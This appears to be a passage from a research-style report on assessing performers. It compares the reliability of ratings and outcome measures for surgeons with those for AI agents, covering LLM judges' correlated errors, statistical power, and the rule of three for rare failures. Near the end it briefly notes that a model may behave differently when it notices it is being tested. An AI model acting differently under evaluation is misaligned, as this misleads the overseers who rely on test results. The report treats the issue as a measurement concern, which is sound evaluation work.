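| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 0.94 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising what the agent had finished, but much worse at deciding whether a step had helped. It also overestimated what was feasible, labelling about 5% of subgoals infeasible where people labelled 15%. Such a judge is better suited to checking results than to scoring each step. Wang and colleagues could test only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, because other models could not handle hundreds of screenshots in one request.

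The annotators agreed with one another much more closely than the doctors who scored emergency care did, even though both groups judged individual decisions. The annotators had detailed guidelines and narrower questions, which probably made agreement easier.

### Why copies of a judge add little

A company that averages ten scores from an unreliable model judge may gain less reliability than it expects, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If one score has a reliability of 0.5, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.91 for the average of ten, but only if the errors are independent. If one copy overlooks a missing backup because the agent's final report sounds confident, the other nine probably will too.

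In a pilot described in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), an LLM judge scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. Identical scores give a reliability of 1.000 even if the scores are bad. The researchers get a more informative figure by rewording the judge's instructions and measuring how much the scores change.

Using different models as judges helps somewhat. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge asked again gave the same verdict 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise finds that scores usually vary much more between judges than between repeated runs.

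But different models also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth this many independent ones:

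k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong about 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Putting this effective number of judges into the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much shared errors can matter. The calculation is only illustrative, because Kohli's correlation is for answers that are right or wrong, not for scores on a scale:

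| Number of judges | Reliability if errors are independent | Reliability if errors correlate at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Shared errors also make judges look more reliable than they are. In this example, half of the variation in each judge's scores reflects real differences and half is error, but two judges' scores would correlate at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.39 = 0.70. A researcher who took this correlation as the reliability of one judge would report 0.70 instead of 0.50. The same could happen when the assessors are surgeons who trained at the same hospital and learned the same prejudices.

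Better models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. That correlation was higher than the 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random seed used in training.

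Hossain and colleagues also combined six frontier models with five weaker ones, which made different mistakes. This raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding judges that make different mistakes is of limited use if they make too many. Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues tested judges on agents' trajectories, where errors could be more or less correlated.

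Testing an agent on more cases doesn't solve this problem either. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that benchmarks scored by models contain a kind of error that more test items cannot reduce. In the earlier example with invented variances, a single assessor's reliability could not exceed 10 / (10 + 2) = 0.83, because scoring more cases would not remove their preference for a particular agent.

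Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to find mistakes that judges share. For example, engineers could review 50 database moves themselves, including some made without a backup, and check whether every judge had overlooked the same missing backups.

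## Do ratings of the work predict the results?

Even ratings that assessors agree on may not predict how patients will fare. Researchers have tested this by asking surgeons to rate videos of one another's operations, then comparing the ratings with the patients' outcomes. In most of these studies, the patients of highly rated surgeons had fewer complications in the first month. But the studies are small, and the ratings were worse at predicting longer-term results or results from a different operation.

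### Ratings and early complications

The best-known study comes from Michigan. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) had 20 surgeons each choose a video of themselves doing a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation for obesity that makes the stomach smaller and reroutes the bowel. At least ten other surgeons rated each video on a version of the OSATS global form, without knowing who was operating. The researchers then compared the ratings with the results of 10,343 patients. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* lists the main differences between the bottom and top quarters, which had five surgeons each:

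| | Lowest-rated surgeons | Highest-rated surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Patients who died | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The lowest-rated surgeons' patients had complications nearly three times as often as the highest-rated surgeons' patients. Years of experience don't explain the difference, because both groups had been practising for 11 years on average.

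*Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal that published the study, objected that surgeons do this bypass in a fairly standard way. Ratings might not predict complications in operations where good surgeons use different approaches.

A later study in Illinois looked at a more varied operation, keyhole removal of the right side of the colon. Seventeen surgeons each sent in one video, which at least ten fellow surgeons and two experts scored both step by step and overall. Average scores ranged from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 5. After adjustment for patients' risk, 20.6% of colon patients treated by the four lowest-rated surgeons had complications, compared with 15.5% of those treated by the five highest-rated. Unplanned repeat operations were also more common among the lowest-rated surgeons' patients (7.2% compared with 4.7%), but death rates were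 similar.

The Illinois researchers also separated complications that clumsy surgery could cause, such as bleeding, from those it probably couldn't, such as pneumonia. Ratings accounted for 20% of the differences between surgeons in the first kind of complication, but only 3% in the second. If the highly rated surgeons had just had healthier patients, both kinds should have been rarer among those patients. With only 17 surgeons, though, the gap could be partly due to chance.

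A bigger problem with comparing the top and bottom surgeons is that the four lowest-rated did only 26 of the 1,120 colon operations, while the five highest-rated did 642. A rate of 20.6% in 26 patients is about five people. The researchers used a statistical model that pulls estimates based on few patients towards the average, which makes the figure less erratic but also makes it depend partly on other surgeons' patients.

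A third study judged surgeons on the same operations that produced the results. It covered 176 keyhole operations for rectal cancer by 34 surgeons in two trials. An assessor watched 385 hours of unedited video and scored how well the surgeon exposed the tissue, carried out each part of the dissection, avoided errors and left the tissue at the end. The researchers then grouped the surgeons by their average scores:

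| | Lowest quarter | Middle half | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median errors in the pelvis | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Operations in the correct layer of tissue | 59% | 89% | 93% |
| Patients with complications within 30 days | 50% | 55% | 23% |

Cancer is more likely to return if the surgeon strays from the correct layer when cutting. Pathologists who didn't know the scores examined the removed tissue to judge whether surgeons had stayed in that layer. The lowest-rated surgeons did much worse on this measure than the rest, but they had no more complications than the middle half. The study found no difference in survival or in how often the cancer came back. However, the cancer returned locally in only 4% of patients, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

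When raters score the same operation that produced the result, the difficulty of the case can affect both. The median score was 43 out of 48 for the easiest operations and 36 for the hardest. A narrow pelvis, for example, can lower a surgeon's score and make complications more likely, even if the surgeon works as well as usual. In this study, the highest-rated surgeons had patients with lower tumours and more treatment before surgery, which usually makes the operation harder. This suggests that easy cases did not produce their good results. However, the scores also included marks for the state of the tissue at the end of the operation, so they partly measured the result itself.

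### Pooling the studies

Woods, Liberman and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes*, searched 1,513 articles and found only seven that rated surgeons on real operations and reported what happened to patients. The seven studies covered 17,932 procedures and 151 surgeons, though one didn't report its number of surgeons.

Across six of the studies, the combined odds ratio for a bad outcome was 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.66. The odds of a complication are the number of patients who have one divided by the number who don't, and an odds ratio below 1 means lower odds for the better-rated surgeons. If 20% of the lowest-rated surgeons' patients had complications, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 0.37 gives odds of 0.0925 for the better-rated surgeons' patients, or a complication rate of about 8.5%.

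The evidence for particular results was mixed. Highly rated surgeons' patients had fewer repeat operations, blockages and bleeds, but Woods and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths, leaks, infections or readmissions. Some of their figures look too precise. The interval for bleeding runs from 0.65 to 0.68, although it comes from just two studies of a fairly rare complication. Their method bases the uncertainty on how much the studies' results differ, and these two had almost identical results.

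Pooling studies can't fix their weak designs either. One of the seven studies followed a single surgeon through 46 prostate operations, and another followed three surgeons through 61 operations to remove part or all of the stomach. *The Effect of Technical Performance on Patient Outcomes in Surgery* reports that 21 of 24 studies linked better technique to better results, but six of those 24 used no assessment tool.

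These studies also don't show whether step scores predict results better than global ratings. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* reports that in the stomach operations, an OSATS score of 29 or less out of 35 was associated with higher odds of a major complication, with an odds ratio of 6.49 but an interval from 1.6 to 26.39. In a study of 20 rectal cancer operations, error counts correlated at 0.61 with blood loss. British surgeons who passed on a procedure-specific form had complications in 8.7% of colon operations, compared with 25% for those who failed. These figures can't be ranked because the studies covered different operations and measured success differently. A fair test would have assessors use both kinds of form on the same videos and compare how well each form predicts results.

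### Results that ratings did not predict

The Michigan surgeons' ratings did not predict how their patients were doing a year later. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, followed 3,631 patients of the same 20 surgeons:

| One year after gastric bypass | Lowest-rated surgeons | Highest-rated surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of excess weight lost | 68.5% | 67.2% |
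| Diabetes resolved | 78.8% | 72.8% |
| High blood pressure resolved | 45.4% | 47.1% |
| Sleep apnoea resolved | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Only the difference in diabetes was statistically significant, and it favoured the lowest-rated surgeons. This doesn't show that worse technique improves diabetes, since one of several comparisons can easily come out significant by chance. More likely, any competently completed bypass changes the patient's digestion in much the same way. If so, technique affects whether the patient gets through the operation safely, while the choice of operation and how the patient lives afterwards matter more for weight. But Scally and colleagues had one-year data for only about a third as many patients as the original study, and the missing patients may have had different results.

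The ratings also did not predict complication rates in a related operation. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) compared the 20 surgeons' bypass ratings with their results in sleeve gastrectomy, which removes much of the stomach but leaves the bowel alone. Complication rates were 5.5% for the lowest-rated surgeons, 6.4% for the middle group and 5.7% for the highest-rated. The highest-rated surgeons were faster, at 76 minutes against 88.

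*Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) tested whether earlier ratings may have failed to predict results because the assessors watched the wrong operation. It used sleeve gastrectomy videos from 25 surgeons, and the ratings still didn't predict the overall complication rate. The highest-rated surgeons had fewer repeat operations (0.24% against 0.92%) and less bleeding (0.85% against 1.27%), so technique may matter for some problems even in a simpler operation. However, these problems are rare whichever surgeon operates.

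The Illinois study leaves it unclear how far ratings of colon operations predict results in other operations. The ratings were associated with complication rates across all of the surgeons' recorded operations, which seems to suggest that they carry over, but more than a third of those operations were colon operations, and the researchers didn't publish separate results for the rest. An overseer who has watched an agent move databases should be similarly cautious about trusting it to change a firewall.

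The newest null result is from *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026), which studied 164 complex robotic operations on organs such as the stomach, pancreas and liver. At least two trained assessors scored short segments of each video with GEARS, the global scale for robotic surgery. More than half of the patients had complications, so there were many bad results to predict. Each extra point on the 25-point scale was associated with 1.218 times the odds of a complication, with an interval from 0.807 to 1.836, which is consistent with no effect.

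The result is also consistent with a large effect. The scores were clustered around 19.9, with a standard deviation of only 0.86. If one surgeon scored a full point higher than another on each of the five scales, their odds of a complication at the favourable end of the interval would be 0.807⁵ = 0.34 times the other's, a slightly bigger benefit than Woods and colleagues' pooled estimate. The study therefore can't show whether a bad robotic surgeon is more dangerous than a good one, because the scores barely varied.

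Favazza and colleagues also adjusted for the length of the operation, and found that each extra minute raised the odds of a complication by 0.7%, or about 52% per hour. Poor technique can both lengthen an operation and make complications more likely, so adjusting for length may have removed part of the effect they were looking for. But a difficult tumour also lengthens an operation, and without the adjustment they would have blamed the surgeon for the tumour's difficulty.

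### Ratings from training

Predicting results before a surgeon starts to operate alone would be more useful. In the United States, training programmes must rate every resident on a national set of scales called the Milestones. On the vascular surgery scales, level 4 out of 5 means the resident is ready to work unsupervised. Two studies compared Milestones ratings with patients' results in the surgeons' first years of practice, and reached different conclusions.

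The first study covered 701 general surgeons and 12,400 operations on patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Surgeons whose programmes had rated them proficient had complications in 23% of their operations, compared with 22% for those rated not yet proficient. Death rates were 5% in both groups. Ratings of technical performance predicted results no better.

The second, Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, looked at 327 vascular surgeons who had repaired 4,213 swollen aortas by passing a graft through an artery. Experts had chosen 15 of the 31 rating scales as relevant to this operation. The researchers compared each surgeon's rating with the average for the same training programme, since some programmes are more generous than others. They found a link with major complications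 only where the average was low:

| Programme's average rating | Odds ratio for each extra point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.26–0.95 |
| 3.75 | 0.68 | 0.44–1.03 |
| 4.00 | 0.92 | 0.65–1.29 |
| 4.25 | 1.24 | 0.77–2.00 |

In a programme with an average rating of 3.50, a trainee rated one point higher than another later had half the odds of a major complication. But the link was weak or absent in programmes with averages of at least 3.77, which were three-quarters of the total. Smith and colleagues suggest that stricter programmes may have used more of the scale. If a programme gives nearly everyone a 4 or 5, its ratings can't show who needs more training.

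The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Smith and colleagues used ratings written for vascular surgery, matched them to one operation and took detailed results from a surgical registry. The earlier study combined 23 kinds of operation and used insurance claims. But the newer result is fragile, because the test for a difference between strict and generous programmes only just reached statistical significance for major complications, and half of the surgeons had done eight or fewer of the operations.

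Ratings may best predict results that are closely related to what the assessor saw. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports that ratings of professionalism and communication predicted how patients later described their doctors' behaviour. For agents, a rating of clear communication might similarly predict whether customers are satisfied, but be of little use in predicting whether their data is safe.

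### How much the surgical designs can show

Few of these studies have enough surgeons. A quarter of 17 or 20 surgeons is four or five people, and replacing one of them could change the result. The Illinois study's correlation between ratings and complication rates was −0.54. With 17 surgeons, this is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to −0.8, by a standard approximation. Having thousands of patients doesn't solve this, because more patients of the same surgeon provide no new evidence about how ratings differ between surgeons.

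In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024) compared ratings of ten surgeons with the results of operations to remove part of a kidney. Each extra point on the 5-point rating was associated with an 8.2-percentage-point lower rate of cancer at the edge of the removed tissue (interval 7.2 to 9.2). For an interval that narrow, the ten surgeons' results would have to fall almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against their ratings. The calculation may instead have treated several hundred patients as independent evidence, even though they shared only ten surgeons.

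Most of the studies also relied on videos that surgeons had chosen themselves. Surgeons in Michigan and Illinois were supposed to send a video of a typical operation, but some may have sent their best. A rating of someone's best work is still informative, though it may miss occasional carelessness. In Illinois, five of the 17 surgeons weren't the main operator in their video, because trainees often take part in these operations.

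A score from a single video is also noisy, however many assessors watch it. Noise usually weakens the score's correlation with results, multiplying it by the square root of the score's reliability. If one video gave a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.76 would appear as −0.76 × √0.5 = −0.54. A weak or null result may therefore mean that the researchers measured skill badly, rather than that skill doesn't matter.

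The hardest problem is confounding, in which something else affects both the rating and the result. The obvious candidate is how often the surgeon operates. In *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety*, surgeons in the lowest quarter for skill did 53 bypasses a year, and those in the highest did 157. Frequent operating probably improves technique, so adjusting for it could hide a real effect of skill. But a surgeon who operates more often may also have a more practised team and nurses who recognise complications early, which could improve results whatever the surgeon's skill.

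Highly rated surgeons may also use different methods from low-rated ones. In the sleeve gastrectomy study by Varban and colleagues, 83% of the highest-rated surgeons reinforced the line of staples and checked the stomach with a camera, while none of the lowest-rated did either. If those precautions prevented bleeding, training everyone to handle instruments gracefully would not reproduce the benefit. Similarly, someone who looked only at how smoothly an agent used the command line could miss that its good results came from taking backups.

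Confounding can also make good surgeons look worse. In the kidney study, higher-rated surgeons more often left the kidney without its blood supply for over 30 minutes. Wang, Wilder and colleagues suggest that other doctors had sent these surgeons the harder cases. The study adjusted for the tumour's size and position, but couldn't account for everything that makes an operation difficult.

None of these studies raised the ratings of randomly chosen surgeons and then checked whether their patients did better. The studies support using ratings to decide whose work to examine more closely, but they are weaker evidence that coaching a surgeon from a 3 to a 4 will prevent a particular number of complications.

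### A quarter of which variation?

In the Illinois study, ratings accounted for about 26% of the variation between surgeons in their average complication rates, after risk adjustment. This figure leaves out differences between patients, most of which arise within each surgeon's practice, so it doesn't mean that technique determines a quarter of what happens to a patient.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The surgeons' complication rates averaged 18%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. For a result that either happens or doesn't, the variance between patients is the probability that it happens multiplied by the probability that it doesn't:

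- variance between surgeons: 0.032² = 0.0010
- variance between patients: 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148
- share of patients' variation that lies between surgeons: 0.0010 / 0.148 = 0.7%
- share that the ratings account for: 0.26 × 0.7% = 0.2%

The statistical model may have made the surgeons look more alike than they are. But even if their true rates varied twice as much, the last figure would be only about 0.7%. Age, other illnesses and luck matter far more to whether a patient has a complication.

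Technique is still important. The complication rates of the highest- and lowest-rated surgeons differed by 5.1 percentage points, or about one extra complication for every 20 patients. That matters to a hospital that does thousands of operations, even though no one can use a surgeon's rating to predict which patients will have complications.

The same distinction applies to agents. A company might find that ratings of care explain a quarter of the differences in failure rates between 17 agents. The ratings would help it choose an agent, but would help very little in predicting whether tonight's database move will fail. To predict that, it would need a measure that distinguishes an agent's good runs from its bad ones.

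### Predicting success from an agent's steps

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) built such a measure in *Divergent Paths*. They had each of three models attempt the same tasks 50 times and kept the tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Task difficulty therefore can't explain why one run did better than another, as case difficulty can in surgery.

The method uses a language model to turn each action, and each response from the environment, into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. A small network called Precog-RM then converts the whole run into a single point. For a new task, the researchers give the network a few successful and failed runs as examples. It averages the points for each group and scores any other run by which average its point is closer to. The researchers trained the network only on whether runs had succeeded, without labelling any step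 as good or bad.

They measured its accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also trained a version that predicts the result while the run is still going, and let it stop a run when it was at least 90% confident:

| Type of task | Accuracy on complete runs | Runs stopped early | Stopped runs predicted correctly |
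|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.93–0.95 | 45% | 84% |
| Calling software functions | 0.87–0.92 | 37% | 90% |
| Diagnosing simulated patients | 0.78–0.87 | Few | Near chance |

Diagnosis was hardest because the model often seemed to have learned the answer in training, whatever questions it asked. In 62–83% of the medical cases, the researchers could not confirm that preventing it from ordering tests reduced its success rate by more than ten percentage points. They left these cases out of the accuracy figures, but the remaining runs were still hard to tell apart. An assessor who sees only the model's actions has little evidence to judge by when the deciding step happens inside the model.

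Gill and colleagues applied these predictions to reinforcement learning by stopping runs early and using the predicted result as the reward. Ordinary training raised a small model's success rate on customer service tasks from 20.8% to 35.0%. One version with early stopping raised it to 31.9% with 47.3% less computation.

Precog-RM detects signs of coming success, though, and there is little reason to think it measures good work. When the researchers gave the network the position of each step, its accuracy fell from 0.906 to 0.814, and shuffling the steps in that version made hardly any difference. The final version ignores order, so its score can't reflect whether an agent backed up a database before or after copying it, which an engineer would want to know.

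It also draws on the environment's responses, such as an error message or a customer's reply. Simpler classifiers predicted success almost as well from these responses alone as from the full record. The responses help forecast the result, as falling blood pressure helps forecast trouble in an operation, but they don't show whether the agent or surgeon was careful.

On new benchmarks, Precog-RM did no better than an untrained network, and sometimes worse, though it did carry over to other models doing similar tasks. If it had learned what good work looks like in general, that should have helped at least a little with unfamiliar kinds of task. A predictor trained on results would probably forecast, correctly and with high confidence, that the agent that moved the database without a backup would succeed.

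### Choosing which successful runs to learn from

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, tried to distinguish better from worse work among successful runs. They started with 155,144 runs in which a coding agent had passed the tests. In one pair of runs on the same task, the first agent fixed the problem in 36 steps, while the second took 73 and repeatedly had to interrupt stuck commands.

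A program gives each run a Trajectory Quality Score, without asking a person or a model judge. It is a weighted average of seven measures:

| What earns a higher score | Weight |
|---|---|
| The text that tools return becomes less varied as the agent narrows its search | 0.30 |
| The agent's actions match what it said it would do | 0.25 |
| The agent works on fewer files as it goes on | 0.10 |
| The agent switches between tools instead of using one over and over | 0.10 |
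| After an error, the agent tries a different tool or file | 0.10 |
| The run has no repeated loops, repeated errors, early stop or lack of real edits | 0.10 |
| The first successful edit comes 20–50% of the way through | 0.05 |

The researchers then trained copies of the same model on 1,024 successful runs each, changing only how they chose the runs, and tested the copies on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

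| Training runs | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.4% |
| Lowest quality scores | 21.8% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest quality scores | 27.6% |
| Highest scores from a model judge, GPT-4o | 28.4% |

Training on the lowest-scoring successes appears to have made the model worse. Length alone doesn't explain the benefit of training on the highest-scoring ones, since training on the shortest runs gave 24.2%, and training on high-scoring runs matched in length to the random ones gave 27.0%.

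This is stronger evidence than surgery has in one respect: the researchers chose what each copy learned from, so differences in practice or in the difficulty of cases can't have produced the result. But they trained each copy only once, and another round of training might have changed the gap between the highest-scoring and random runs, which is 14 problems out of 500. The apparently larger benefit on hard problems, 6.7% against 2.2%, comes from solving three problems instead of one.

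The score seems to capture part of what people mean by good work. Li and colleagues asked software engineering students to compare pairs of successful runs on the same task, without seeing the scores. The students preferred the higher-scoring run 79% of the time, excluding pairs where the verdict changed when the runs swapped places. Since both runs in each pair had succeeded, the students can't have been choosing the one that worked. Only one student judged each pair, so the experiment doesn't show how much students would agree with one another.

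But success still shaped the score, because the researchers kept a measure only if it tended to rank passing runs above failing ones on the same task. The final score did this 73% of the time. A precaution that takes extra steps and rarely affects the tests, such as making a backup, would rank runs no better than chance, so the researchers would have left it out. The score is therefore best understood as measuring efficient habits that tend to go with success, some of which people also value for their own sake. It doesn't measure whether the agent fixed the real cause of a problem or took unnecessary risks.

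The database agent could do very well on this score. It ran few unnecessary commands, did what it said it would do and met no errors. To test whether ratings of care predict results, researchers would need tasks in which care affects the results. They could have engineers rate several agents on ordinary database moves, then have the same agents do new moves in which a disk sometimes fails. If the low-rated agents lost more data, the ratings would have predicted a difference that the ordinary moves could not show.

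## How much can results alone reveal?

An assessor who looks only at results can miss careless work for two reasons. There may be too few results for a rare failure to show up, or the results being checked may not be affected by what the performer did wrong. Surgeons nearly always have too few results. Developers can test an agent thousands of times, which is enough to reveal common failures but not rare disasters, and no number of tests will reveal a fault that does not affect the result being checked.

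### Why death rates rarely expose a poor surgeon

In June 2013 the National Health Service in England published death rates for individual surgeons' patients for the first time. Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) calculated the statistical power of these figures, meaning the chance that they would detect a surgeon who was performing poorly, in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*.

The median colon cancer surgeon had done 55 operations in three years, and the national median death rate within 90 days was 3%. With 55 operations, there is only about a 20% chance of detecting a surgeon whose true death rate is 9%, three times the national median.

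The arithmetic starts with how many deaths to expect. In 55 operations an average surgeon would have 55 × 0.03 = 1.65 deaths, and the poor surgeon 55 × 0.09 = 4.95. Since an average surgeon can easily have a few extra deaths through bad luck, the analysis flags only surgeons above a limit. With the formula Harrison and colleagues used, the Wilson method, the limit for 55 operations is 11.4%, or 6.3 deaths, so it takes seven deaths to stand out. The chance that exactly k of the poor surgeon's patients die is:

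P(k) = C(55, k) × 0.09^k × 0.91^(55 − k)

Here C(55, k) is the number of ways to pick k patients out of 55. Adding up P(0) to P(6) gives 0.78, so the chance of seven or more deaths is 0.22.

A limit of seven is stricter than it needs to be. Harrison and colleagues describe a limit that an average surgeon would exceed by chance 2.5% of the time, and five deaths would come close to that. But a lower limit also flags more surgeons who were merely unlucky. Harrison and colleagues' data covered 742 colon surgeons. Suppose each did 55 operations, 37 of them had a true death rate of 9%, and the other 705 were average:

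| Deaths needed to flag a surgeon | Chance of flagging a poor surgeon | Chance of flagging an average surgeon | Poor surgeons found | Average surgeons flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 2.4% | 21 of 37 | 17 of 705 |
| 7 | 22% | 0.1% | 8 of 37 | 1 of 705 |

With a limit of five, nearly half of the flagged surgeons would have done nothing wrong. Risk adjustment could make their patients more comparable, but it wouldn't increase the number of operations. According to Harrison and colleagues, a 90% chance of detection would require more than 200 operations per surgeon.

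Poor performance is even harder to detect in safer operations. About 0.4% of hip replacement patients died within 90 days, and a surgeon with five times that rate would have to do more than 500 operations a year for an 80% chance of detection. For thyroid and weight-loss surgery, with death rates below 0.1%, a whole career would probably not be enough. Every surgeon but one was rated acceptable in the published figures, but Harrison and colleagues argue that these ratings are not reliable evidence of acceptable performance.

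Death rates can reveal poor performance more easily in some specialties than in others. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons* (2013) reports that about three-quarters of heart and hip-fracture surgeons do enough operations in three years for poor performance to be detectable, but only 17% of bowel cancer surgeons do.

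### Using commoner results

Complication rates distinguish poorly between surgeons who do few operations, even though complications are more common than deaths and so should distinguish surgeons better. In an analysis of 123,141 operations by 2,724 surgeons at 51 Illinois hospitals, the median reliability of a surgeon's rate was below 0.1 for each of seven kinds of bad result. This means that for a typical surgeon, more than 90% of the variation in measured rates was noise.

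The main reason is that the median surgeon in the data had only 17 operations. The earlier Illinois study of colon surgery gives a rough idea of the effect. Surgeons' complication rates there had a variance of about 0.0010, and the variance between patients was 0.148. The noise in one surgeon's rate is the variance between patients divided by the number of operations, so for 17 operations:

reliability = 0.0010 / (0.0010 + 0.148/17) = 0.10

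By the same formula, a reliability of 0.80 would take nearly 600 operations. About 200 operations would give 0.57, which fits what Hall, Huffman and colleagues (2015) found in *Profiling Individual Surgeon Performance Using Information from a High-Quality Clinical Registry*. The 197 surgeons they studied had done about 200 operations each. Complication rates could distinguish some of these surgeons with moderate or good reliability, but death rates identified no outliers.

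The difference is largest in operations with many complications. Gurusamy, Toon and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons*, calculated that after 50 pancreatic operations, a surgeon would stand out if their complication rate were 1.4 times the average, but their death rate would have to be more than five times the average to stand out. About 47% of patients have complications after these operations, and 3.1% die.

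However, a common result may matter less to patients. Gurusamy and colleagues point out that the usual classifications of complications don't separate those that leave a permanent disability from the rest.

A surgeon's results also depend on the hospital. *Variation in outcomes after metabolic bariatric surgery* (Bruinsma, Nienhuijs and colleagues, 2025) analysed 30,610 Dutch patients who had weight-loss surgery. Differences between surgeons accounted for only 0.5–1.5% of the total variation in results, and differences between hospitals for 2.7–15.2%. An agent's results similarly depend on the tools and permissions a company gives it, so a bad result at one company may be weak evidence about the agent itself.

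### What clean runs can prove

Common failures are much easier to measure in agents than in surgeons. Suppose one agent fails in 3% of database moves and another in 9%, matching the two surgeons' death rates. In 1,000 test moves each, they would fail about 30 and 90 times. Luck would typically shift those counts by only about 5 and 9, so a developer could easily tell the agents apart.

Rare disasters are different, because a developer may never see one in testing. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of a rule for estimating how common such events could be. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

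It follows from the chance of a clean record. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, an agent that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure with probability 0.99^300 = 0.049. So 300 clean runs still allow a failure rate of 1%:

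| Clean runs | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures per million moves at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the clean runs don't show that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day.

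Measuring a rare failure rate precisely takes even more runs than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about 10 million runs.

### Why even that limit can be too optimistic

The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent. Three hundred surgeons who each do one operation have different training and habits, whereas 300 copies of an agent share the same model and flaws.

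Suppose a developer has an agent move ten databases 30 times each, and all 300 runs succeed. If the database alone determines whether the agent fails, the developer has done only ten independent tests. The agent could fail on 26% of databases and still have a 5% chance of passing all ten (0.74^10 = 0.05). The rule of three, applied to all 300 runs, would have suggested an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate (3/300).

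Failures cluster like this in at least some tasks. Kim and colleagues took school arithmetic problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of a model's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For two other models, a single value in another problem accounted for 86% and 81% of the failures. Taking a model's most common answer over several attempts removed random slips, but the remaining failures were even more concentrated. These were small models doing simple arithmetic, so failures on long tasks may be less concentrated.

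Shared flaws can also cause many failures at once. If an update to database software triggers a flaw, every copy of the agent may fail on the same day, and a low average failure rate would not reveal this risk.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the 300 test databases are small and tidy, the 1% limit applies only to small, tidy databases. OpenAI has tried to address this problem by simulating real use before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts from these simulations with how often GPT-5-series models misbehaved after release, using about 1.3 million real conversations. But most of its experiments left out conversations with attached files, and agents that rely heavily on tools were especially hard to simulate because the simulation has to include the systems they act on. A model may also behave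 differently if it notices that it is being tested, and the researchers examined whether models are less likely to notice this in simulated use than in handwritten tests.

### Looking for rare failures on purpose

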